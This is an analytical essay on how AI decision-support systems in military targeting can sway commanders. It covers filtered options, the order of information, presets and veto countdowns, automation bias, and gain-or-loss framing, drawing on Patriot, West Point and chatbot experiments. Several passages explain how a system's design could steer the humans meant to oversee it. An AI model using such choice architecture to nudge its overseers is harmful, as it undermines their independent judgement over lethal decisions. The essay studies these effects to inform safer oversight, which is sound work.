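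Altinger and colleagues suggest that doctors may have sorted the options into anti-inflammatories and everything else, then taken the larger group as a hint about what to do. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors were 11 percentage points less likely to choose aggressive treatments when those treatments shared a single line and each preferred treatment had its own. Their trial is stronger evidence than the 1995 test of family doctors because it was larger and they registered it in advance. But it still used online scenarios, and its groups were unusually unbalanced for a randomised trial. Women made up 58% of the doctors who saw one alternative and 41% of the others.

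The two findings predict opposite effects on commanders. Suppose a screen offers one strike and the option of holding fire, and the software then adds a second, similar strike. If Redelmeier and Shafir's result applied, more commanders would hold fire, because choosing between the strikes is hard. If Altinger and colleagues' result applied, more would strike, because two of the three options would be strikes. Neither study included military officers, and a designer who wanted to steer commanders couldn't rely on either effect. Leaving an option out is much more dependable, as long as nobody else suggests it.

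### Target lists without other options

Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* that the central danger of AI in targeting is that it can leave out options. He distinguishes this from automation bias, or relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In Talbert's triage trap, the system has already filtered out the other targets, and the commander can only approve the one that remains. He argues that military doctrine covers who may decide and how commanders delegate, but assumes that commanders can still see their options. The Royal Australian Air Force gives the same warning on a short learning page but adds no evidence of its own.

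Talbert's main contemporary example is Israel's Lavender software. He cites reports that operators spent little time reviewing the targets it proposed. Under such pressure, he says, non-strike options may never reach the reviewer, or may be there in name only. He calls the reporting "politically contested" and says his argument doesn't depend on it. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the original account in April 2024, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he gave each target about 20 seconds. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

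Even if the officers' account is accurate, it supports Talbert only in part. A reviewer who can reject a name has at least one alternative to a strike, and a reviewer who approves it within seconds is neglecting that alternative, which is closer to automation bias. Options between a strike and doing nothing are more likely to disappear, because a list of names has no row for them. These include watching a house for another day, waiting until a family has left, or attempting a capture. For example, a hypothetical commander values an immediate strike at 50, letting the target go at 30, and another day of surveillance at 70. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the commander approves the strike despite valuing surveillance more.

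Talbert describes a clearer, though small, case of filtering from his own experience. In a training exercise, he played on the enemy side, which used AI to monitor hotel cameras. A member of the opposing team left by a side exit with his head down, in a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera's feed below more confident matches elsewhere. Analysts found him only after another sensor suggested he had left and one of them rewound the footage by hand. The software had not malfunctioned, and without the other sensor nobody would have had a reason to look. The example involves missing information rather than a missing course of action, and Talbert presents it as an illustration, not proof.

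Software could also add options to the list. MIT Sloan's *What is intelligent choice architecture?* describes business systems that create, rank and present choices, and credits them with "surfacing hidden opportunities" that managers would otherwise miss. The researchers interviewed senior leaders in six industry groups, so the claim reflects what executives believe about these tools. A similar benefit is plausible in military planning, given how quickly a system like COA-GPT drafts plans.

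It is less clear whether those plans would differ enough to matter. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked dozens of language models open-ended questions and found that each model tended to repeat itself and that different models gave strikingly similar answers. The questions came from ordinary chatbot use, not military planning, and the study didn't test officers. If the pattern holds for courses of action, a staff that asks a second model for the option the first one missed may get much the same list.

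## Does the order of options and information change the decision?

An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the sequence in which a person sees the same options or facts. A commander's decision can be affected by the order in which courses of action are listed, or by the order in which facts about a situation, such as an unidentified aircraft, arrive. Software can affect both, since it sorts the list and also sets when an alert appears or which fact opens a summary. Nearly all the military experiments concern the order of facts, so they are only indirect evidence about ranked lists.

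### How each report moves a belief

The standard account is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In this model, a person starts from a current belief, the anchor, and adjusts it as each new item arrives. According to Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, the central idea is that the same piece of disconfirming information has a greater impact when the anchor is larger. Confirming information moves a low belief more than a high one.

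In a simplified form, with *B* as the current belief on a scale from 0 to 1:

after confirming news: new belief = *B* + *g* × (1 − *B*)

after disconfirming news: new belief = *B* − *b* × *B*

Here *g* and *b*, also between 0 and 1, combine the strength of the item with the person's sensitivity to that kind of news.

In an invented example, an air defence officer puts the chance that an aircraft is friendly at 50%. The aircraft is flying along an agreed safe corridor, which suggests it is friendly, but it does not answer a radio challenge. Both pieces of evidence have a strength of 0.3.

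| Sequence | Start | After first item | After second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, then no answer | 50% | 65% | **45.5%** |
| No answer, then corridor | 50% | 35% | **54.5%** |

The gap is 9 percentage points. An officer who fires whenever an aircraft seems more likely hostile than friendly would fire in the first case and hold in the second. The gap always equals *g* × *b*, whatever the starting belief, so it grows as the conflicting items get stronger. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, both sequences give the same answer unless the order itself carries information. Two equally strong items would then cancel out, and the officer would return to 50%.

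Psychologists call the extra weight given to late items a recency effect, and the extra weight given to early ones a primacy effect. The model predicts recency when items conflict and the person states a belief after each one. If both items point the same way, the formulas above give the same result in either order. Primacy can appear when the person gives a single judgment at the end of a short, simple series, because the first item sets the anchor and the person weighs the rest together. It can also appear in a long series, as attention fades. An officer watching a live feed and a commander reading a summary an hour later could therefore favor opposite conclusions from the same facts.

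Researchers outside the armed forces have long used the model, especially in accounting, where *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) describes it as an integral part of research on order effects. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when the evidence conflicted, and more of it when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the model predicts. But in an experiment by Sarnoff, only about a third of participants showed order dependence, by overreacting to conflicting signals. If the same were true of officers, an average gap of 9 points could come from a third of them shifting by 27 points while the rest didn't shift at all.

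### The Patriot experiments

Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The officers who operate it have to judge, sometimes within seconds, whether an aircraft on their screen is friendly or hostile and whether to engage it. Leonard Adelman and his colleagues spent much of the 1990s testing whether the model held for these officers.

The series began with Adelman and Bresnick (1992), in *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments*. A short account of their simulator work at Fort Bliss, Texas, *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (1995), reports that, under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different sequence identified aircraft differently and took different engagement actions. The change in actions matters more here than the change in identification, because a shift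 in a stated probability would be harmless if it never changed whether anyone fired. The result fitted the theory, but only under those conditions.

Adelman and Bresnick studied order effects again with Martin Tolcott in *Examining the Effect of Information Order on Expert Judgment* (1993). Tolcott's earlier findings with two other colleagues, in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (1989), fit poorly with recency. They asked Army intelligence analysts to predict the enemy's most likely avenue of approach, then gave them three rounds of updated reports containing some items that supported each analyst's first view and others that contradicted it. The analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise as the situation developed. They usually recognised contradictory evidence but gave it less weight, and they sometimes took it for deliberate deception. The study did not reverse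 the order of the reports, so it is evidence that first views persist but does not measure an order effect.

In 1996 Adelman, Bresnick and three co-authors tested Patriot officers again and found a primacy effect, meaning that the early information dominated, although the model had predicted that the late information would. They attributed this to officers using the first facts to form an explanation of what the aircraft was doing and then interpreting the later facts to fit it, rather than simply moving a belief up and down.

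In another invented case, an aircraft follows the safe corridor and then leaves it. An officer who already believes it is friendly may conclude that the pilot is lost or the aircraft is damaged. If the aircraft starts outside the corridor and then enters it, an officer who already suspects it is hostile may conclude that an enemy is using the corridor as cover. In the belief-adjustment model, leaving the corridor is evidence against the aircraft being friendly, so it can only lower that belief. But if officers reinterpret the event, it can leave the belief unchanged or even strengthen it.

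Adelman's 1997 follow-up study of Patriot officers, *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, examined when each effect appears. He reports that primacy occurs when officers can explain away the most recent fact, and recency when they can't. Both individuals and two-person teams reinterpreted facts this way, so working in pairs did not reliably prevent it.

This rule reconciles the earlier results, but it is hard to apply in advance. Someone who wanted to steer an officer through the sequence of information would need to know which facts that officer could explain away, and ambiguous facts are common in war. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, 1996) describes a commander who expects an attack on a port from the south. The southern enemy force then destroys a bridge on its own route and goes silent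 on the radio. The commander could read this as proof that the attack will come from elsewhere, or as a ruse to hide an attack from the south.

In their experiment, 43 US Army officers showed both tendencies. The officers rated their agreement with an assessment, read an update and rated it again. They tended to abandon the assessment too readily on some problems and hold on to it too long on others. The comparison group, which received no training, had only eight officers, so the study is weak evidence of how common each error is. The results do suggest that which error officers make depends heavily on the problem.

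### Bias or pattern-matching?

In *Information Order and Outcome Framing*, Perrin and colleagues (2001) put active-duty US Navy officers through a ship-defence simulation and found that the order of information affected the officers' judgments. They also addressed a dispute that runs through all of this research, over whether experienced officers who respond to order are making a mistake.

Researchers who study decisions in realistic settings doubt that order effects are errors. In Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), a collection on such research, Marvin Cohen raised six challenges to the usual claims of decision bias and proposed an alternative account. The objection extends to order effects because the sequence of events is often informative. An aircraft that turns toward a ship after a warning is more worrying than one that was already heading toward it when warned. An officer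 who has learned to recognise the first pattern is using information that a tally of separate facts would miss.

A clear test of whether order affects decisions needs a task in which the order carries no information and the right answer is known. *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 2000) used something close to such a task, though the participants were 140 undergraduates. Each student played the commanding officer of a naval ship and received two facts about an aircraft, one at a time and in either order: whether it was on a commercial air route, and whether it gave a friendly response to a warning. After each fact, the student rated the chance that the aircraft was friendly on a scale from 0 to 100.

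Before training, the students' ratings averaged 41.9 when the good news came first and 50.8 when it came last. This 8.9-point recency effect is hard to defend as pattern-matching, because the students had not yet had a chance to learn any patterns in the task.

The students then had four blocks of 36 practice trials, in which they could find out the aircraft's true identity after each decision. In one group, half of the practice aircraft with one good sign and one bad sign were friendly. The recency effect was still there after the first block but had disappeared in every group by the third. Wang and colleagues put this down to confidence, arguing that people stop overreacting to the latest sign as they learn how often aircraft with each combination of signs are friendly.

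In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, recency persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. Wang's training may have done more because it gave students feedback, showing them the right answer over a hundred times. Patriot officers are far better trained than undergraduates, yet the sequence still affected them, perhaps because few of them ever find out whether an ambiguous aircraft was hostile. According to Kahneman and Klein, skilled intuition requires regular practice with feedback, which is hard to get in air defence.

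Which side is right about the officers hardly affects whether software can steer them by reordering information. Suppose the software delays a radar track and shows a newer radio report first. An officer who assumes that events happened in the order shown on the screen will see a pattern that never happened. This habit is sensible, but it depends on the display preserving the real order.

### Position in a list

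A separate body of research covers ranked lists, mostly those used by shoppers, voters and people using search engines. Two of its results help show what would carry over to commanders. *The Power of Rankings* (Raluca Ursu, 2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. A hotel's position strongly affected whether customers clicked on it, but not whether they booked it once they had clicked. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) studied elections in California, where officials draw lots to set the order of candidates on the ballot. In general elections, being listed first helped minor-party candidates but made no clear difference to major-party candidates.

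Position therefore seems to matter most when a list is too long to read or the chooser has no strong view. A commander who sits through a briefing on three courses of action will hear about all three, so the hotel result suggests their order would have little effect. That result applies much better to a list of several hundred possible targets, or to the dozens of plans that COA-GPT can draft, where nobody may ever open the entries near the bottom.

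The closest military evidence is a randomised trial at the US Military Academy at West Point, reported in Grose's *The Effect of Presented Order on Preference Order in High-Stakes Decisions*. In the trial, 1,100 cadets ranked possible Army assignments. An algorithm used their rankings to match them to posts, so the rankings could affect their careers. The order in which the assignments were listed had small but statistically significant effects on the rankings. This is good evidence that high stakes don't eliminate order effects. But the cadets were choosing their own future jobs, which is a very different decision from choosing how a brigade should take a town.

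A short list could still affect a commander's decision by giving one plan an early advantage. In *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013) start from the established finding that once people lean towards one alternative during a decision, they evaluate new information in a way that favours it. If the first plan in the briefing sounds workable, the commander may start to favour it before hearing the second. The commander would then judge later facts about enemy strength or supply as more favourable to that plan than they are. This would resemble the primacy effect in the 1996 Patriot study, except that the commander would be judging a plan rather than an aircraft's identity.

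Order may also affect which plans the commander compares. *Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction Effect* tests whether order changes the effect of a decoy when people judge the areas of rectangles. Its premise is that people compare a few options at a time, so features of the task can influence which ones they compare. A decoy might work better right after the plan it resembles than at the other end of the briefing, but judgments about rectangles are weak evidence for that.

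It is not even certain whether position effects favour early or late options. Survey researchers have often found that people favour early answers when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. A commander may read a ranked list of plans on a screen and then hear a staff officer go through the same plans aloud.

When an AI system ranks options, the first one usually has the best score. A commander who picks it may be trusting the score, which could be reasonable, rather than being influenced by its position. To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter has to shuffle the options so that their order doesn't depend on their scores.

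No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of order on officers choosing among three complete courses of action, whether written by people or software. Such an experiment would not be difficult. If the order is random and has no effect, officers should choose the first plan listed a third of the time, whatever their preferences. By a standard calculation, an experiment with about 180 officers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 33% to 43%. Detecting a rise to only 36% would take nearly 2,000 officers, and detecting an effect as small as the one at West Point might take that many.

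## How strongly does a recommended or preset option pull?

Systems that rank options often mark the first one as top-rated. Software can also prepare an option, or even start carrying it out, before the commander has chosen it. Suppose a system rates an air strike on a missile launcher above an artillery strike. It could present the air strike in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the commander finds | If the commander does nothing | To use artillery instead |
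|---|---|---|---|
| Marked recommendation | Both strikes listed, the air strike labelled "best" | No strike | Select artillery and confirm |
| Preselected option | The air strike already ticked | No strike | Move the tick, then confirm |
| Drafted orders | Finished orders for the air strike | No strike | Wait for someone to write the artillery orders |
| Veto | A countdown to the air strike | The air strike goes ahead | Stop it in time, then order artillery |

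Only the veto arrangement is strictly a default, because it is the only one in which the option takes effect without a decision. Researchers use the word more loosely. In many of their experiments, the default is a pre-ticked box that counts if the person submits the form unchanged. Going by public descriptions, Maven's asset recommender belongs in the first row.

The pull should grow from one row to the next, because departing from the air strike takes more work or leaves less time. This order is expected rather than shown by experiment.

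Drafted orders can sway even a commander with no bias at all. Suppose the commander values the air strike at 60 and the artillery strike at 70, but the artillery strike loses half a point for every minute of delay, because the launcher may move:

value of artillery = 70 − 0.5 × minutes needed to write the orders

If the artillery orders take 20 minutes to write, the two strikes are equally valuable. If they take 40 minutes, the artillery strike is worth only 50, and the commander is right to choose the air strike. In that case, the choice of which orders to write first has settled the decision. Software that drafts orders in seconds could remove this problem if it drafts both sets, but it could also create the problem if it drafts only one.

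*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) opens with a fictional scene in which an officer's screen fills with strike orders, new tasks for air defence units and a NATO notification, none of which she requested. A 60-second countdown appears. The drafted orders go out only if she presses "authorize", so she is under time pressure to approve them, but they won't proceed by default if she fails to veto them.

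Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence from real exercises is more modest, and they call it anecdotal. In a US Army War College wargame in July 2025, a team asked a language model for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan didn't account for limited resources. The players realised this after half an hour, but one still deferred to the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team adjusted late and nearly lost. One remark can't show how often officers react this way.

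The Patriot air defence system already has a veto arrangement, an automatic mode in which it engages threats unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the batteries' operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software.

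A veto arrangement, in which a strike goes ahead unless someone stops it, also changes what counts as inaction. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This leniency normally favours a commander who holds fire, but under a veto arrangement it favours one who lets the strike happen.

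### Why a preset might work

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) sets out three explanations for the effect of defaults, which lead to different predictions for a commander who must justify the decision.

One explanation is that people keep the preset because changing it takes work. If so, a ticked box should hardly affect a commander who has time to think, because the effort of a click is trivial compared with the consequences of a strike. The effect would be stronger if a headquarters required written reasons only from commanders who depart from the recommendation, since rejecting it would then take more work than accepting it.

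People may also treat a preset as advice from whoever chose it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the source. This implied endorsement could matter a good deal to a commander who expects an inquiry, because the commander could defend the decision by saying that the system and the staff both recommended it. If presets influence people only because they seem like advice, a preset should have no pull on a commander who knows it was picked at random.

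The remaining explanation is that the preset becomes the reference point for judging the other options. If the air strike is preset, switching to artillery means giving up speed to gain safety for the pilots, whereas if artillery is preset, switching to the air strike means giving up that safety to gain speed. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so whichever option is preset has an advantage, and a commander who departs from it has to justify what was given up. This pull could persist even if the commander learns that the preset was arbitrary. In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, merely labelling a policy "the status quo" made it more attractive.

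To compare the explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained assistants rate how strongly each mechanism operated in 58 sets of results. Presets that implied endorsement or looked like the status quo had larger effects, although the status quo result weakened under a stricter statistical method. Presets that saved more effort did not have detectably larger effects. The researchers caution that the ratings were rough and that few of the experiments made switching difficult. Chile, by contrast, later required a notarised statement from anyone who wanted to opt out of organ donation. Waiting 40 minutes for new orders is more like getting a document notarised than ticking a different box, so the finding on effort is weak evidence about drafted orders.

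### The dispute over how well nudges work

The 58 sets of results cover 73,675 people. The preset had an average effect of 0.68, or 0.63 after adjusting for results that came from the same study or article. These figures are values of Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the preset raised uptake by about 27 percentage points. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were inconclusive and two showed the opposite effect.

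These figures compare a preset for an option with a preset against it, so they can overstate the effect of adding a preset to a screen that had none. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of people agreed to donate when donating was the preset, 42% when not donating was the preset, and 79% when they had to choose with no preset. Compared with no preset, the preset for donating added 3 percentage points and the preset against it removed 37. This suggests that a preset has little effect on commanders when most of them would choose that option anyway, and more effect when it goes against their usual choice. *The Limits of Defaults* adds that more recent studies have found smaller and less consistent effects.

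Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves every option available. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on nudges of all kinds and found an average effect size of 0.43. They also found moderate publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

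Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought publication bias was severe. Correcting for it reduced the average effect to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. The corrected evidence favoured an average effect of zero for nudges that inform or remind people, but was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults.

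The table below converts these averages into a more familiar form, assuming that half of a group would choose an option without the nudge and that the strength of people's preferences follows a bell curve.

| Estimate | Average effect (*d*) | Share choosing the option with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, opt-out against opt-in (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 0.68 | 75% |
| All nudges, uncorrected (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.43 | 67% |
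| Structural nudges, corrected (Maier and colleagues) | 0.12 to 0.23 | 55% to 59% |
| All nudges, corrected (Maier and colleagues) | 0.04 to 0.11 | 52% to 54% |

*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a Replication Index blog post, disputes the correction. In the data, 91% of the effects are positive. The correction assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, which would mean that many nudges backfired and the results went unpublished. But the data are also consistent with most nudges doing very little, some working well and few backfiring. Even under the correction's own assumptions, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of between 0.26 and 0.44. The post has not been peer reviewed, but its main point about the assumption is sound, and published results alone can't settle which account is right.

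An average over such different studies is a poor guide to the effect of any one screen. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calls averages of this kind meaningless. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions and customers ate more. That result can't be used to predict how a pre-ticked box would affect a strike decision.

Researchers can avoid publication bias by studying trials run by government agencies, because they can obtain all of an agency's results, including the disappointing ones. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to selective publication.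 But the government trials mostly tested letters, emails and similar messages, and hardly any used defaults. They give good reason to expect little from rewording a message, but they don't establish how much a true default changes behaviour, and even some sceptics of nudging make an exception for defaults.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested how a recommendation affects future officers' decisions. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet completed ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. Cadets gave an answer, in most rounds saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer. The screen described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in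 testing.

For comparison, they used 702 people from a 2022 survey in nine countries. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice (summary statistics) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer (main comparison) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
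| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when AI advice was correct | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper gives two sets of switching rates and does not reconcile them, but cadets switched roughly 40% less often than the public in both. The rates for wrong advice are lower in one set mainly because it also counts rounds in which the AI was right. The higher rates are more useful, and they are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They show that cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and the public between one time in six and one in five. These rates cover only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

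Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust matched what the adviser deserved better than the young civilians' trust did. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The young civilians barely distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets.

In this experiment, the description of one adviser as "tested" was uninformative, because Kahn and colleagues decided at random whether each piece of advice was right. The "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, and the cadets had little chance to discover this. Trusting a tested system more is reasonable, but the cadets were responding to the on-screen description, and a false description could have influenced them just as much.

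The cadets were also better at the task. They averaged 77% in the practice rounds, while the public averaged 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

Training may be another part of it, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it made the difference. The groups differed in nationality and sex, and AI changed rapidly in the three years between the two surveys. Only 45% of invited cadets took part, in return for a small amount of course credit.

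The experiment covered only one form of automation bias, errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. It couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. A cadet sorting pictures of aircraft for a few minutes is also in a very different situation from a commander choosing between plans with a staff in the room.

### "Cognitive surrender"

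Participants at West Point committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which may have protected their judgment. People who consult an AI system before answering seem to follow it far more often.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, run at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and online. Participants worked on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

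In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of an AI system's answer "cognitive surrender".

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's effect. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and participants without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Those who could consult a faulty chatbot got 68.5% wrong, so access to it raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points. Assuming access had no effect on people who didn't consult the chatbot, the increase was about 27 points among those who did. That is still a large effect, and a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points.

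Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people were about as confident in their answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. These ratings don't fit the description in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, which reports that users in this research relied on the AI's judgment "even when they know it's wrong".

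The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants who consulted a faulty chatbot followed it about as often with the time limit (72%) as without it (75%). Time pressure lowered accuracy overall, but it did not clearly make people worse at telling good advice from bad.

Money and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants, and followed correct advice slightly more often. The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Commanders have far stronger incentives to be right but, like Patriot officers, they rarely get such prompt feedback. Shaw and Nave tested no officers, and solving a puzzle with one correct answer is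 different from choosing a course of action.

### Rejecting good advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgment. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. In other experiments, people have preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's.

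Aversion to a system's output can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that Aegis recorded the aircraft as climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

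In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues counted a participant as showing algorithm aversion whenever they did not switch after correct AI advice. This measure produced the figures of about 45% in the table, and it probably overstates the aversion. The cadets' rate is based on 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%), so it seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

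### When following is sensible

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. How much better it has to be depends on the person's own accuracy. Let *c* be the commander's chance of identifying an aircraft correctly and *s* the system's. If their errors are independent and friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common, then when the two disagree:

chance that the system is right = *s*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*s*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *s*)]

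When a person and the system disagree, the system is more likely to be right if it is more accurate than the person. If someone with the cadets' practice score of 77% disagrees with a system that is right 90% of the time, the system has a 73% chance of being right, so following it is usually correct. For someone with the public's score of 52%, that chance rises to 89%. If the system is right only half the time, like the AI in the experiment, the chance falls to 23% for the cadet, who should ignore it.

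Whether to follow a recommendation depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on how likely the recommendation is to be right. Suppose the system identifies an aircraft as an enemy, the cadet disagrees, and shooting down a friendly aircraft would be nine times as bad as letting an enemy escape. Firing then makes sense only if the chance that the aircraft is an enemy is above 90%. If the chance is 73%, the cadet should hold fire even though the system is probably right.

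People also tend to check a system less when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Checking less is a sensible way to save time while the system performs as before, but it becomes dangerous when conditions change, because the commander's trust is based on how the system performed under the old conditions.

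An organisation's procedures can also require more trust in a system than it deserves. Kahn and colleagues argue that an officer who follows such procedures is not showing automation bias, because the fault lies with whoever wrote them. They apply a similar distinction to Israel's Lavender software. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the software's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

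There is no obvious way to apply the formula to a recommended course of action. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so testers can count how often a system identifies one correctly. But whether the air strike is "best" depends on the weights somebody chose, as in a decision matrix, so testers can't count how often that label is correct.

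## Does describing outcomes as gains or losses change what officers choose?

A staff officer can describe a plan that rescues 200 of 600 trapped soldiers as saving 200 lives or as losing 400. Both descriptions are accurate, but a framing effect could lead a commander to approve the plan under one and reject it under the other.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard demonstration in 1981. Participants imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these participants, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under one and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die under the other. In that group,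 78% chose the gamble.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky had already set out their explanation, prospect theory, in 1979 as an alternative to expected utility theory. In expected utility theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the highest total. Real choices often depart from this. *Risk, Decision Frames, and Experience* (Hayden and Thomas, 1982) describes a pair of Kahneman and Tversky's problems in which 8 out of 10 people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 out of 100 preferred the gamble. Both times, most people chose the option with the worse average outcome, since an 80% chance of gaining or losing $4,000 averages a gain or loss of $3,200.

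Prospect theory has four main parts:

- Reference point: people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, rather than by where they end up in total.
- Value function: each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Going from no survivors to 100 feels like a bigger change than going from 500 to 600.
- Loss aversion: a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size.
- Probability weighting: people give small probabilities too much weight, and moderate and large ones too little.

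In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on these ideas:

value of a gain of *x* = *x*^0.88

value of a loss of *x* = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

weight given to a probability *p* = *p*^*c* ÷ (*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*)^(1/*c*)

*c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and a certain outcome has a weight of 1. These values of *c* came from 25 graduate students choosing between sums of money, so they can illustrate how the theory works but can't predict what a commander would do.

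### A rescue of 600 soldiers

In an invented example, 600 soldiers are trapped. Plan A certainly brings out 200 of them. Plan B has a one-third chance of bringing out all 600 and a two-thirds chance of bringing out nobody. If the briefing describes lives saved, the reference point is that everyone dies:

Plan A: 200^0.88 ≈ 106

Plan B: 0.336 × 600^0.88 ≈ 94

If the briefing describes lives lost, the reference point is that everyone lives:

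Plan A: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439

Plan B: 0.564 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 ≈ −353

The model picks the plan with the higher score, which is the certain plan in the first briefing and the gamble in the second. The number of soldiers who survive under each plan is the same in both briefings.

The reversal comes from the curve of the value function. Without any probability weighting, Plan A would still score higher in the first comparison, at 106 to 93, and Plan B would still score higher in the second, at −418 to −439. Loss aversion, which people often cite as the cause, has no part in the reversal. It multiplies both scores in the second briefing by 2.25, which leaves their order unchanged.

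Loss aversion matters when a single plan could bring either a gain or a loss. If the commander has already accepted that 400 soldiers will die, Plan A brings neither, while Plan B carries a chance of 400 extra survivors and a larger chance of 200 extra deaths.

| Reference point | Plan A (certain) | Plan B (gamble) | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 die | **106** | 94 | A |
| Nobody dies | −439 | **−353** | B |
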